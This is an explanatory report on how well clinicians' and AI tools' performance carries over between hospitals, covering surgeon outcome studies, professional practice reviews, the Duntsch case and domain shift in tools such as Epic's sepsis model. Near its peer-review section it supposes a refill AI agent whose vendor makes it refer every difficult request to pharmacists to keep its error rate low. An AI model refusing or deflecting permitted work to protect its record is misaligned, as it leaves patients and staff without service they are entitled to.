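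The groups are somewhat uncertain. The sample averages about 38 patients and two deaths per surgeon, so luck will have put some surgeons in the wrong group. Grouping reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. But Mourot got similar results when forming the groups in other ways and when leaving out emergency operations.

If Mourot is right, Hospital B should consider both how good the surgeon's record is and where she earned it. Good results at a weak hospital are strong evidence of her skill, because the hospital could have done little to make up for her mistakes. At an excellent hospital, a mediocre surgeon could get the same results as a superb one if the intensive care unit kept saving her patients. Hospital B could learn more from her complication rate, which should depend less than her death rate on how well the hospital rescues patients who develop complications.

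### Clinicians who move

Studies of doctors who change jobs add evidence from outside surgery. *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* (Molitor, 2016) followed 3,089 cardiologists who moved between American regions from 1998 to 2012. It measured a treatment choice, namely whether a heart attack patient had cardiac catheterisation within two days of admission. In this procedure, a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Regions differ considerably in how often their cardiologists catheterise patients this early.

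Cardiologists who moved changed their rate of early catheterisation by about two-thirds of the difference between the old region's rate and the new one's. A cardiologist who left a region where 40% of patients had the procedure early for one where 50% did would raise her rate by almost 7 percentage points. The change came at once, with no further drift in later years, and doctors late in their careers adapted about as much as younger ones. In the version published in 2018, Molitor put the first-year change at 0.6 to 0.8 points for each point of difference.

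Before the move, doctors bound for more aggressive regions had treated patients much like their colleagues did, which suggests that they had not simply chosen regions that already suited them. Missing equipment was not the main cause either, since 89% of the patients were in hospitals that could perform the procedure. Healthcare Economist (2022) adds that the particular hospital mattered significantly more than the region.

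Molitor measured what doctors chose to do, not how well they did it. A cardiologist who adopts local habits may become no better or worse. But the result limits what a new employer can learn from a doctor's past decisions, because many of them reflect the previous employer's habits.

Temporary doctors, known as locums, arrive at short notice and often leave before they know the hospital, so any harm from unfamiliarity should be easy to see in their patients' outcomes. Daniel Blumenthal of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues looked for such harm in 1.8 million Medicare admissions from 2009 to 2014, nearly 40,000 of them under locums. Harvard Medical School's *When the Doctor’s Away* reports that 8.8% of locums' patients died within a month, compared with 8.7% of regular staff's patients. The two groups of patients were similar, according to the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Locums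 vs F/T Hospitalists*.

With 40,000 patients, chance could move the locums' rate by about 0.3 points either way. The result therefore makes it unlikely that locums do much harm, but the study could have missed a small harm. The locums were hospitalists, who look after general medical inpatients, and their work may depend less on a practised team than a heart operation does.

Results were somewhat worse at hospitals that seldom used locums. Blumenthal suggested that these hospitals might be remote, short of money or less able to support a temporary doctor. They may also have had little practice at receiving newcomers, in which case part of the risk of a move depends on how well the hospital prepares.

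Evidence from England is mostly opinion. In *The use of locum doctors in the NHS*, a survey answered by 98 NHS trusts, respondents generally rated locums' care as the same as permanent doctors' or somewhat worse, and named unfamiliarity as a drawback. *Comparing the clinical practice and prescribing safety of locum and permanent doctors* points out that permanent staff often stigmatise locums and blame them for problems, so such ratings need caution. Some American hospitals reduce the risk by restricting the work locums can do. In *Impact of Locum Tenens Providers on Delivery of Pediatric Surgical Care* (2025), 14% of children's surgery practices reported doing this, for example by keeping locums from trauma operations.

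### How much belongs to the person

Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in patients' outcomes is due to the surgeon and how much to the hospital. In *The contribution of the anaesthetist to risk‐adjusted mortality after cardiac surgery*, Papachristofi, Sharples and colleagues (2015) analysed 110,769 heart operations at ten British centres. They attributed 4.00% of the variation in deaths to the surgeon, 0.25% to the anaesthetist and none to the centre. The rest was due to the patient's condition or unexplained.

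Four percent is a larger effect than it sounds, because it is a share of the variation among individual patients, most of which no surgeon could affect. By the usual formula for such models, it means that a surgeon one standard deviation worse than average raises a typical patient's risk of death from 1.8% to about 2.6%.

*Provider-hospital "fit" and patient outcomes* found that in Massachusetts bypass surgery, the hospital mattered but the surgeon made little difference. Huesch studied 12,983 admissions from 2002 to 2004 and estimated separate effects for the hospital, the surgeon and the combination of the two, or "fit". Fit had a small but meaningful effect on practices during the operation, on medication and on where patients went after discharge. Differences among patients and hospitals accounted for almost all the variation in deaths and readmissions.

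The studies' designs explain some of this disagreement. Each of the 127 British surgeons appears at only one centre, so Papachristofi and colleagues could not see how anyone performed elsewhere, and the 4% attributed to surgeons includes any effect of how well they fit their own hospitals. The ten centres were all large and had volunteered, so they may have been unusually alike. Huesch's sample had at most a few hundred deaths to divide among hospitals, surgeons and surgeon-hospital pairs, too few to rule out a modest effect of fit.

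*Determinants of outcomes following surgery for type A acute aortic dissection*, a British analysis of emergency surgery for a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, falls between the two. It gives a variance of 0.21 for surgeons and 0.13 for centres, so surgeons accounted for about 60% of the combined variation. The situation in schools is roughly similar. Mourot cites Jackson's estimate that 10 to 40% of what people usually credit to a teacher comes from the match between teacher and school.

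No single figure describes how much of a clinician's performance carries over. For treatment choices, Molitor's result attributes about one-third of the variation to the doctor and two-thirds to the place. For deaths after heart surgery, a reasonable guess is that somewhat more than half of what distinguishes one surgeon's results from another's carries over to a new hospital. The Massachusetts results point to a lower share, and Mourot's suggest that the share is higher for the best surgeons and lower for the weakest.

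## Whether hospital checks catch incompetent clinicians

A surgeon's record at Hospital A predicts only part of how she will do at Hospital B, so Hospital B also relies on its own checks, mainly FPPE (the closer review that follows each new privilege) and OPPE (the routine review of everyone who holds privileges). These checks can protect patients only if reviewers notice bad work. The evidence that they do is fairly weak, and hospitals that find a dangerous clinician often do so because a colleague or patient complained.

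### A direct test of routine review

*The Joint Commission's Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation Process* (Donnelly, Podberesky and colleagues, 2024) reports that six American hospital systems reviewed 12,854 clinicians in the 2022 cycle. None of them lost privileges, had them limited or failed to get them renewed because of OPPE data alone.

The reviews cost about $50 per clinician a year in staff time, or roughly $645,000 for the six systems. The extrapolated national cost is $78.54 million a year. These figures are based on estimates of the hours that analysts, department heads and administrators spend on OPPE.

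A count of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If an event fails to occur in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n, which here is 1 in 4,300. At that rate, about 365 clinicians a year nationwide would lose some or all of their privileges through OPPE, at a cost of about $215,000 each. That might be good value if each of them would otherwise have seriously injured several patients. But this is the most favourable reading of the data, and it assumes that the six systems are typical. They may not be, since most of the researchers work at children's hospitals.

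The study may also undercount OPPE's successes, because it counted only cases in which OPPE was the sole cause. Suppose a department head sees a high infection rate in a surgeon's OPPE data, asks the theatre nurses about her, hears worrying stories and orders an FPPE, and the surgeon then resigns. OPPE would have prompted the investigation, but the study would probably not have counted the case.

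The study also couldn't measure deterrence. A surgeon who knows that her department tracks her complications may ask for help sooner, or give up an operation she rarely performs. Measuring this effect would take similar hospitals without OPPE, which are hard to find because OPPE is required for accreditation. Nobody knows how many of the 12,854 clinicians were incompetent, so the study can't show what share OPPE missed, though at least one of them probably should have been removed.

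The Joint Commission replied in the same journal in March 2024. According to *Review of Article*, a summary by a law firm that defends doctors, the Commission's representative called OPPE essential for early detection and emphasised that hospitals can choose their own measures. The Commission's guidance also gives the purpose of OPPE as "early detection and response to performance issues". This is a fair point, because a problem caught early may never lead to a loss of privileges, but it needs evidence, such as a count of clinicians whose work improved after OPPE flagged it. The freedom to choose measures is a weaker defence, because hospitals often choose poor ones.

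### What hospitals put in the files

The standard, *MS.08.01.03* (2023), allows for good evidence. It suggests that departments look at the outcomes of operations, the use of blood and drugs, requests for tests, and patterns of illness and death. They may gather this by reading charts, watching the clinician work, or talking to the consultants, surgical assistants and nurses who treat the same patients.

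Many hospitals do much less. According to Vargas, three of the four most common types of finding against the medical staff standards in the Joint Commission's 2025 surveys concerned OPPE requirements. Inspectors found that some clinicians had no OPPE data when their privileges came up for renewal. Some hospitals reviewed clinicians only every two years, though their own policies required a review every six months. Others relied on a department chief's opinion without data, or gave each clinician the average figures for the whole group, which cannot be used to tell a bad clinician from her colleagues.

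The files with gaps included those of telemedicine clinicians and clinicians who rarely worked at the hospital, the people a hospital knows least about. Another accreditor has found similar problems. *Surveyor Newsletter 2025* (2025) gives a citation frequency of 26% for that accreditor's OPPE requirement.

One explanation for the zero is that hospitals do OPPE carelessly. But even a careful hospital with accurate records of every death would miss most bad surgeons, because too few of their patients die.

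### Too few deaths to judge a surgeon

In June 2013, England's National Health Service began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. Researchers warned almost immediately that the rates would miss poor performers. According to a summary of their *Lancet* paper, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), a heart surgeon does about 100 operations a year, but a typical bowel cancer surgeon does only about 10 bowel cancer operations. Identifying even six in ten of the truly poor bowel cancer surgeons from one year's results would require a typical caseload ten times larger.

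Pooling several years of data helps somewhat, but a bad surgeon keeps treating patients in the meantime. With three years of data, about three-quarters of heart and hip fracture surgeons had done enough operations for poor performance to show. The share was 17% for bowel cancer surgeons and 9% for surgeons who remove the gullet or stomach, and it rose to about a third with five years of data.

*Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) repeated the exercise with published British figures for six kinds of operation. The table below shows how many deaths to expect among the patients of an average surgeon, and of one whose patients die three times as often. The average surgeon's figure is the typical caseload multiplied by the national death rate.

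| Operation | Typical caseload in the published data | National death rate | Expected deaths, average surgeon | Expected deaths at triple the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 55 | 3.0% | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Gullet or stomach cancer | 23 | 4.5% | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Planned repair of the abdominal aorta | 32 | 2.2% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Hip replacement | 48 | 0.4% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Thyroid removal | 69 | 0.08% | 0.06 | 0.17 |
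| Weight-loss surgery | 75 | 0.07% | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The colon cancer figures show why detection fails. Harrison and colleagues treated a surgeon as an outlier if her patients' death rate exceeded a limit that an average surgeon would rarely cross by chance. For 55 operations, that limit is seven deaths. A surgeon whose patients die at triple the normal rate should expect five deaths, and she will reach seven only about one time in five. Otherwise, her published result will look acceptable. She would need more than 200 operations for the method to have a 90% chance of catching her.

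The hospital could investigate sooner, say at five deaths. It would then catch about 56% of surgeons with triple the normal death rate, but it would also flag about 2.4% of average surgeons who had been unlucky. The British data covered 742 colon surgeons. If seven of them had triple the normal rate, the stricter rule would catch about four, along with about 18 average ones. That may be acceptable if the hospital then carefully reviews the flagged surgeons' cases, but not if it suspends them.

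For safer operations, no threshold helps much. A thyroid surgeon is unlikely to do enough operations in her career to give a good chance of detecting a death rate five times the average. So it is not very reassuring that the published figures rated all but one of more than 3,000 surgeons as acceptable. Hospital B should treat a normal death rate as a lack of evidence against a surgeon, which is much weaker than evidence that she is competent.

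Heart surgeons have larger caseloads, but the number flagged as outliers still depends on the method. *Challenges in outlier surgeon assessment in the era of public reporting* (Mao, Resnic and colleagues, 2019) applied three accepted methods to 33,394 bypass operations by 136 surgeons, about 245 each over five years. The methods flagged three, two and eight surgeons. For aortic valve replacement, they flagged one, none and eleven of 113 surgeons. No surgeon who did both operations was an outlier in both.

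The method that flagged the most surgeons was also less consistent from one period to another, which suggests that some of the extra surgeons it flagged were just unlucky. A hospital has to use its own judgment, not just statistics, to decide whether it is worse to flag a competent surgeon or to miss an incompetent one.

Harrison and colleagues recommend measuring more common outcomes, such as well-defined complications, and tracking results case by case instead of waiting for a report every few years. They would use rare events mostly to judge whole hospitals.

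This problem is smaller for an AI agent. An agent that processes 200 refill requests a day handles as many cases in a morning as a colon surgeon does in three years. But a large caseload helps reveal incompetence only if someone correctly identifies the errors in it.

### When reviewers read the same case

Because deaths reveal so little, hospitals ask clinicians to read a colleague's charts and judge the care, but these judgments vary a lot. In Hayward and Hofer's *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), 14 trained internists carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at veterans' hospitals. Their ratings of whether a death was preventable had a reliability of 0.34 for two reviewers, where 1 means perfect consistency, so one internist could easily blame poor care for a death that another considered unavoidable.

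Reviewers also judge the same care more harshly when the patient does badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one. Reviewers will therefore tend to overrate an anaesthetist who takes a bad risk without harming the patient, and underrate one who does everything right but has an unlucky patient.

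This also affects the record of Hospital A's agent, because physicians will not always agree on which of its approvals were serious errors. If Hospital B's pharmacists later find 40 errors in 10,000 requests, the agent may have become worse, or the pharmacists may be stricter than Hospital A's. The hospitals could check by having both groups judge the same few hundred cases without seeing each other's answers.

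Chart review works even less well when a hospital uses it to discipline people as well as to teach them. Radiologists have long scored each other's readings, and many hospitals include the resulting error rates in OPPE. Donnelly and colleagues reviewed the previous 15 years of literature and found that radiologists saw this as punitive and that it had damaged safety culture. A radiologist who records a colleague's missed tumour may be adding to a case against that colleague, who will later score the radiologist's own work. Both therefore have a reason to be lenient, and if they are, the recorded error rate falls without any improvement in their readings.

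*Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* accepts that hospitals must protect patients from unfit clinicians, but argues for peer review that doesn't punish. A hospital could separate these aims by letting radiologists discuss their mistakes in confidence and having outsiders score a separate sample to judge competence. This would cost more, but might be better value than collecting untrustworthy scores.

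### Warnings that do not travel

When Hospital A discovers that a surgeon is dangerous, Hospital B should learn of it from the NPDB, but only if Hospital A takes formal action and reports it.

The inspector general of the federal health department found in 1995 that about 75% of hospitals had reported no actions against clinicians to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) between its opening in September 1990 and the end of 1993. By the end of 2007, almost 50% had still never reported one, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. Before the data bank opened, the government expected about 5,000 hospital reports a year, but the average over the first 17 years was about 650.

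Some of these hospitals were small, and one with 20 doctors could easily go 17 years without a serious case to report, so the 50% figure does not mean that half of all hospitals broke the law. The gap between 5,000 expected reports and 650 actual ones is harder to explain without wrongdoing, although the forecast may have been too high.

Hospitals have good reasons to avoid reporting. A formal action can lead to a hearing, a lawsuit and the loss of a surgeon who brings in a lot of money. The hospital can usually avoid all this by letting her leave quietly or keeping a suspension to 30 days. The harm then falls on future patients, most of them at another hospital.

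Even when a hospital reports an action against a surgeon, the surgeon's licence may not be affected. In 2011, Public Citizen looked at 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had reported an action against their privileges, and found that 55% had faced no licence action from any state. Some of the hospital actions may not have justified action on the licence. Still, Hospital B can't infer from a clean licence that no hospital has ever restricted the surgeon.

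Finally, these checks can catch an incompetent clinician only if the new hospital runs them. Failure to query the NPDB became one of the ten most common medical staff findings in the 2025 surveys, and Vargas describes hospitals that ran the query only after granting privileges. In several cases, contracted radiologists and cardiologists were treating patients without going through the hospital's credentialing.

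### Christopher Duntsch

The case of Christopher Duntsch, a Dallas neurosurgeon, shows how these gaps can combine. Laura Beil reported the case for ProPublica in *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal* (2018).

When Duntsch finished his training in Tennessee, he had done fewer than 100 operations, far fewer than most neurosurgeons have by that stage. His medical degree, doctorate and good references would have given a patient no reason to worry, and in 2011 Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano gave him privileges.

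Duntsch's operations went badly almost from the start. In February 2012, his friend Jerry Summers woke from neck surgery unable to move his arms or legs. Baylor stopped Duntsch from operating for about a month, then let him return. In March, Kellie Martin bled to death after a routine back operation. Duntsch resigned in April. Baylor did not report him to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), and he left with a letter that recorded no restriction or suspension of his privileges.

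In July, Dallas Medical Center gave Duntsch temporary privileges. Within days, Floella Brown had a fatal stroke after he damaged an artery in her neck. The next day he operated on Mary Efurd, leaving hardware in the wrong place and cutting off a nerve root. Robert Henderson, the surgeon who repaired the damage, was so shocked that he wondered whether Duntsch was an impostor, and he complained to the Texas Medical Board. Duntsch was gone from the hospital within the week.

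Duntsch went on operating elsewhere for almost another year. In June 2013, he left Jeff Glidewell with a hole in his oesophagus and a surgical sponge in his neck. The board suspended his licence later that month. By then he had operated on 37 patients in Dallas. Of these, 33 had been injured and two had died. A jury convicted him in 2017 of harming Efurd, and he received a life sentence.

Waiting for a death rate based on 37 operations would have taken far too long to catch him. The surgeons and nurses who worked beside him could see within one or two operations that something was badly wrong, but that knowledge wasn't passed on. Each new hospital had his credentials but lacked the most important evidence from the previous one.

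Duntsch was an extreme case, and most incompetent clinicians must be harder to recognise. But his case is a reason for Hospital B to phone an applicant's former colleagues instead of relying on a letter from the administration. If the applicant is an AI agent, Hospital B would speak to Hospital A's pharmacists as well as its executives and the vendor.

### What does bring problems to light

Colleagues often know when a clinician is incompetent, but they don't always report it. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 1,891 American doctors. Seventeen percent personally knew of an incompetent colleague in their own hospital, group or practice, and two-thirds of these doctors said they had reported the person. The true share may be lower, since few people like to admit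 that they stayed silent. Doctors who hadn't reported a colleague most often said that somebody else was dealing with the problem or that nothing would happen if they did. The second belief had some basis, given how hospitals use the NPDB.

Patients' complaints are informative too, because they are concentrated among a few doctors. Bismark, Spittal and colleagues studied almost 19,000 formal complaints made in Australia over about a decade and found that 3% of the country's doctors accounted for 49% of them (*Identification of Doctors at Risk of Recurrent Complaints*, 2013).

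There is some evidence that patient complaints predict harm, even though a complaint may be about rudeness or a long wait, which need not reflect a surgeon's skill. *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons With Increased Risk for Postoperative Complications* (Cooper, Guillamondegui and colleagues, 2017) compared complaints about 817 American surgeons with the results of 32,125 operations. Complications were about 14% more common among patients of surgeons in the top quarter for complaints than among patients of those in the bottom quarter. That difference is far too small to condemn any one surgeon, but it is a sensible reason to look at the work of those who receive many complaints.

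In British Columbia, Canada, the body that licenses doctors sends an assessor from a doctor's own field to read a sample of her records and discuss them with her. It also collects questionnaires from her colleagues, co-workers and patients. Alberta's regulator introduced similar questionnaires in the late 1990s and also visits some practices. A visit can reveal problems that death rates can't, such as a doctor who never follows up abnormal test results.

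The value of a visit depends heavily on which doctors the regulator chooses. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of doctors are unsafe, and that a visit flags 80% of unsafe doctors and 10% of safe ones. If the regulator visits 1,000 doctors at random, it will flag 16 unsafe doctors and 98 safe ones, so about six out of seven flags will be wrong. If it instead visits 1,000 doctors with several complaints each, and 20% of that group are unsafe, it will flag 160 unsafe doctors and 80 safe ones, so a third of the flags will be wrong.

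The same visit is therefore much more trustworthy when there was already reason for concern, and the rate of problems found among doctors chosen for a visit is a poor guide to the rate among doctors in general. Because complaints determine who gets a visit, a charming but incompetent doctor may never get one.

An AI agent may benefit from the same kind of charm. Patients are unlikely to complain when the agent quickly approves the medicine they asked for, even if the approval was dangerous, but a refusal annoys them immediately. Hospital B would probably hear a lot about the agent's excessive caution and very little about its worst mistakes, so it would have to look for those mistakes itself.

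### Reviews used against competent doctors

A hospital that makes it easy to accuse a clinician will also receive some false accusations. A well-documented example is *Patrick v. Burget*. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, declined a partnership in the local clinic and set up his own practice. The clinic's doctors, who dominated the staff of the town's only hospital, began proceedings to end his privileges there. Patrick resigned before the hospital reached a decision. A jury found that the doctors had used the review to get rid of a competitor and awarded him $650,000, which the trial court tripled under antitrust law. An appeals court overturned the verdict, but the US Supreme Court restored it in 1988.

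Congress worried that such awards would frighten honest reviewers. The 1986 law that created the NPDB also protects reviewers from damages if they follow a fair procedure and reasonably believe they are improving care. This protection makes it easier to act against a dangerous surgeon, but harder for a good surgeon to win compensation after an unfair review.

Nobody knows how common the abuse is. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* reports a survey with about 120 answers to most questions. Only 28% of respondents said they were always told when someone filed a report about them, and 62% said their hospital applied the process inconsistently. About 86% linked focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) to burnout, and 4% saw any benefit to patient care. Individual respondents described department chairs who targeted their enemies, and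 high earners whom nobody ever reported.

These percentages cannot be applied to doctors in general, because a survey on this subject is likely to attract people who feel that a review has wronged them. Some of those reviews may have been justified, and an incompetent surgeon could give much the same answers as one who was treated unfairly. The law firm's summary claims that hospitals use FPPE and OPPE to drive out competent doctors, but the firm earns its money by defending doctors and gives no figures.

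The survey is more useful as a list of ways a review can go wrong. Of the respondents, 71% reported delays or defensive medicine, and 57% said they avoided complex cases. If a surgeon turns away the sickest patients because she fears a review, her results will improve while those patients lose their chance of treatment.

The same could happen with an agent. A vendor that would lose its contract over a few wrong approvals has a strong incentive to make the agent send every difficult request to a pharmacist. The agent's error rate would fall, but Hospital B would again have the refill queue it wanted to get rid of. The hospital should therefore count unnecessary referrals as well as wrong approvals.

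## Why the same AI tool performs differently at another hospital

An AI tool's accuracy often changes between hospitals because their patients, diseases and record-keeping differ. This happens even when the software's settings are fixed, so that it gives the same output for the same input wherever it runs. Domain shift is the general term for a difference between the conditions in which developers built or tested a system and those in which people use it. Most of the research concerns tools that predict or classify. Agents that act face further changes, but these problems affect them too because they read the same charts.

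### Four kinds of domain shift

Let x stand for the information a tool receives about a patient, and y for the right answer. For a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, x might be the patient's temperature, pulse and blood tests, and y is whether the patient has sepsis. P(x) describes how common each kind of patient is, P(y) how common sepsis is, and P(y|x) how likely sepsis is in a patient with particular readings.

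| What changes | Notation | Example at Hospital B | Can Hospital B see it without knowing the right answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | P(x) | More patients with failing kidneys | Yes, by comparing inputs |
| How common the condition is | P(y) | Fewer patients with sepsis | Usually, from the tool's outputs, if little else differs |
| What the inputs imply | P(y\|x) | The same X-ray pattern usually means a different infection | No |
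| How staff record data | P(recorded x \| true x) | Kidney disease appears in letters but not in the problem list | Only if the records look different |

An agent's error rate can change with the mix of patients, even if it handles each kind of patient exactly as before. Suppose 1,000 of Hospital A's 10,000 refill requests came from patients with failing kidneys, and the agent made 11 of its 20 serious errors on these and 9 on all the others. If 3,000 of every 10,000 requests at Hospital B come from such patients, Hospital B should expect 33 errors on them and 7 on the rest, for a total of 40, double Hospital A's rate. Hospital B could work this out before the agent handled any of its requests, but only if Hospital A broke down its errors by type of patient.

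Changes in what the inputs imply are harder to anticipate. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, gives the example of hazy patches on a chest X-ray that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 afterwards. A tool from 2019 would still detect the patches but give the wrong diagnosis. What a test result implies can even vary within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine departments and found that in some of them, white cell counts and creatinine, which doctors routinely use to identify sepsis, did not separate septic patients from others. Only lactate was associated with sepsis in all nine.

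P(y|x) also changes when a disease such as sepsis becomes rarer, because the same fever is then less likely to indicate it. But if patients with sepsis look the same as before (P(x|y) is constant), the hospital can correct the tool by rescaling its probabilities. After COVID-19 arrived, the hospital would have needed new examples to correct it.

A tool can make mistakes when hospitals record medically identical patients differently. At the university hospital in Bern, doctors often list a stroke patient's other illnesses together under risk factors instead of as separate diagnoses. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, a language model adapted to Bern's notes had an F1 score of 0.92 there and 0.88 on American discharge summaries. (F1 combines the share of true cases a tool finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)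 For the refill agent, an empty list of other medicines might mean "takes none" at Hospital A and "nobody has asked" at Hospital B.

An expert usually has to determine the right answers, so it matters which changes a hospital can detect without those answers. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* by altering the mix of X-rays, mammograms and eye photographs. Comparing a tool's outputs with its earlier ones worked best for changes in disease frequency, but caught fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-rays. Comparing the new images with earlier ones caught most of those, but missed more than half of the changes in disease frequency. With 500 new images, a combination of the two methods correctly identified a change in disease frequency 85% of the time on average,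 and a change of scanner 89% of the time.

The method assumes that P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, is the same at both sites. If only this relationship has changed, the unlabelled data look the same at both hospitals, and comparing them can't reveal the problem. A detected change also doesn't prove that the tool has become less accurate, since it may work equally well on the new patients. A hospital can use the comparison to decide when to check the tool's outputs against the correct answers, but it still has to do that check.

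### The same tool where the disease is rarer

Suppose a warning tool has 80% sensitivity, meaning it alerts for 80% of patients who have a condition, and 90% specificity, meaning it gives no alert for 90% of those who don't. At Hospital A, 10% of patients have the condition. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have it, and the tool alerts for 80 of them. It also alerts for 90 of the 900 who don't have it. So 80 of its 170 alerts, or 47%, are correct.

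At Hospital B, only 2% have the condition. The arithmetic is then the same as for a regulator's visits to randomly chosen doctors: 16 true alerts and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only 14% are right. The general formula, with p for the proportion of patients who have the condition, is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The tool has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals. But 47% of its alerts are real at Hospital A, while nurses at Hospital B get six false alarms for each real one and may start to ignore the alerts. To match Hospital A's 47% without missing more patients, the tool would have to flag less than 2% of healthy patients at Hospital B, down from 10%.

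This is the easiest kind of shift to plan for, because Hospital B can put its own p into the formula. The result will be wrong if sensitivity and specificity also differ at Hospital B, and they often do.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis warning tool in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1.

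*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The model alerted for 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of its alerts were right. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group for whom a warning is most useful.

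Much of this gap, often cited as a failure to transfer, came from how the two sides measured success. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. Hospital B should therefore ask how a vendor defined an error or a success before comparing any figures.

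Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would have been appropriate for doctors and nurses. That would have reduced false alarms, but the tool would have missed even more patients, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.63 because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

Research that applied one measure at several hospitals provides better evidence of domain shift. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing,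 to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it across 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right this time. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

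Even the improved tool behaved quite differently from site to site:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The worked example shows the same effect. The thresholds also show why a hospital shouldn't copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have had many more false alarms.

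Local routines also mattered. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. The tool therefore could not reliably warn of sepsis in patients who met the criteria within that hour and before a blood count. These patients made up 30% of those with sepsis at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The AUC figures exclude them, so they overstate the tool's usefulness, particularly at Michigan.

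The second version held up better within one organisation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it at nine Massachusetts hospitals. The AUC was 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at two critical access hospitals. But all nine use the same records system, and the tool had been trained on about 250,000 of the organisation's own patient encounters, so this is weak evidence about a hospital outside the group. The AUC varied more with the definition of sepsis than with the type of hospital, with overall values of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions.

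### A network that could recognise the hospital

An AI tool may also do well at the sites where its developers trained it by relying on clues unrelated to disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the NIH images. A separate network correctly identified an X-ray's source more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the left and right markers on the images.

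Recognising the hospital was therefore almost enough to predict pneumonia. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital got an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. The network trained on both hospitals got 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The 0.931 was misleading from the start, so the fall does not show a loss of skill. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network within each hospital, where recognising the hospital is no help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Indiana's result was no worse than these. It is also imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

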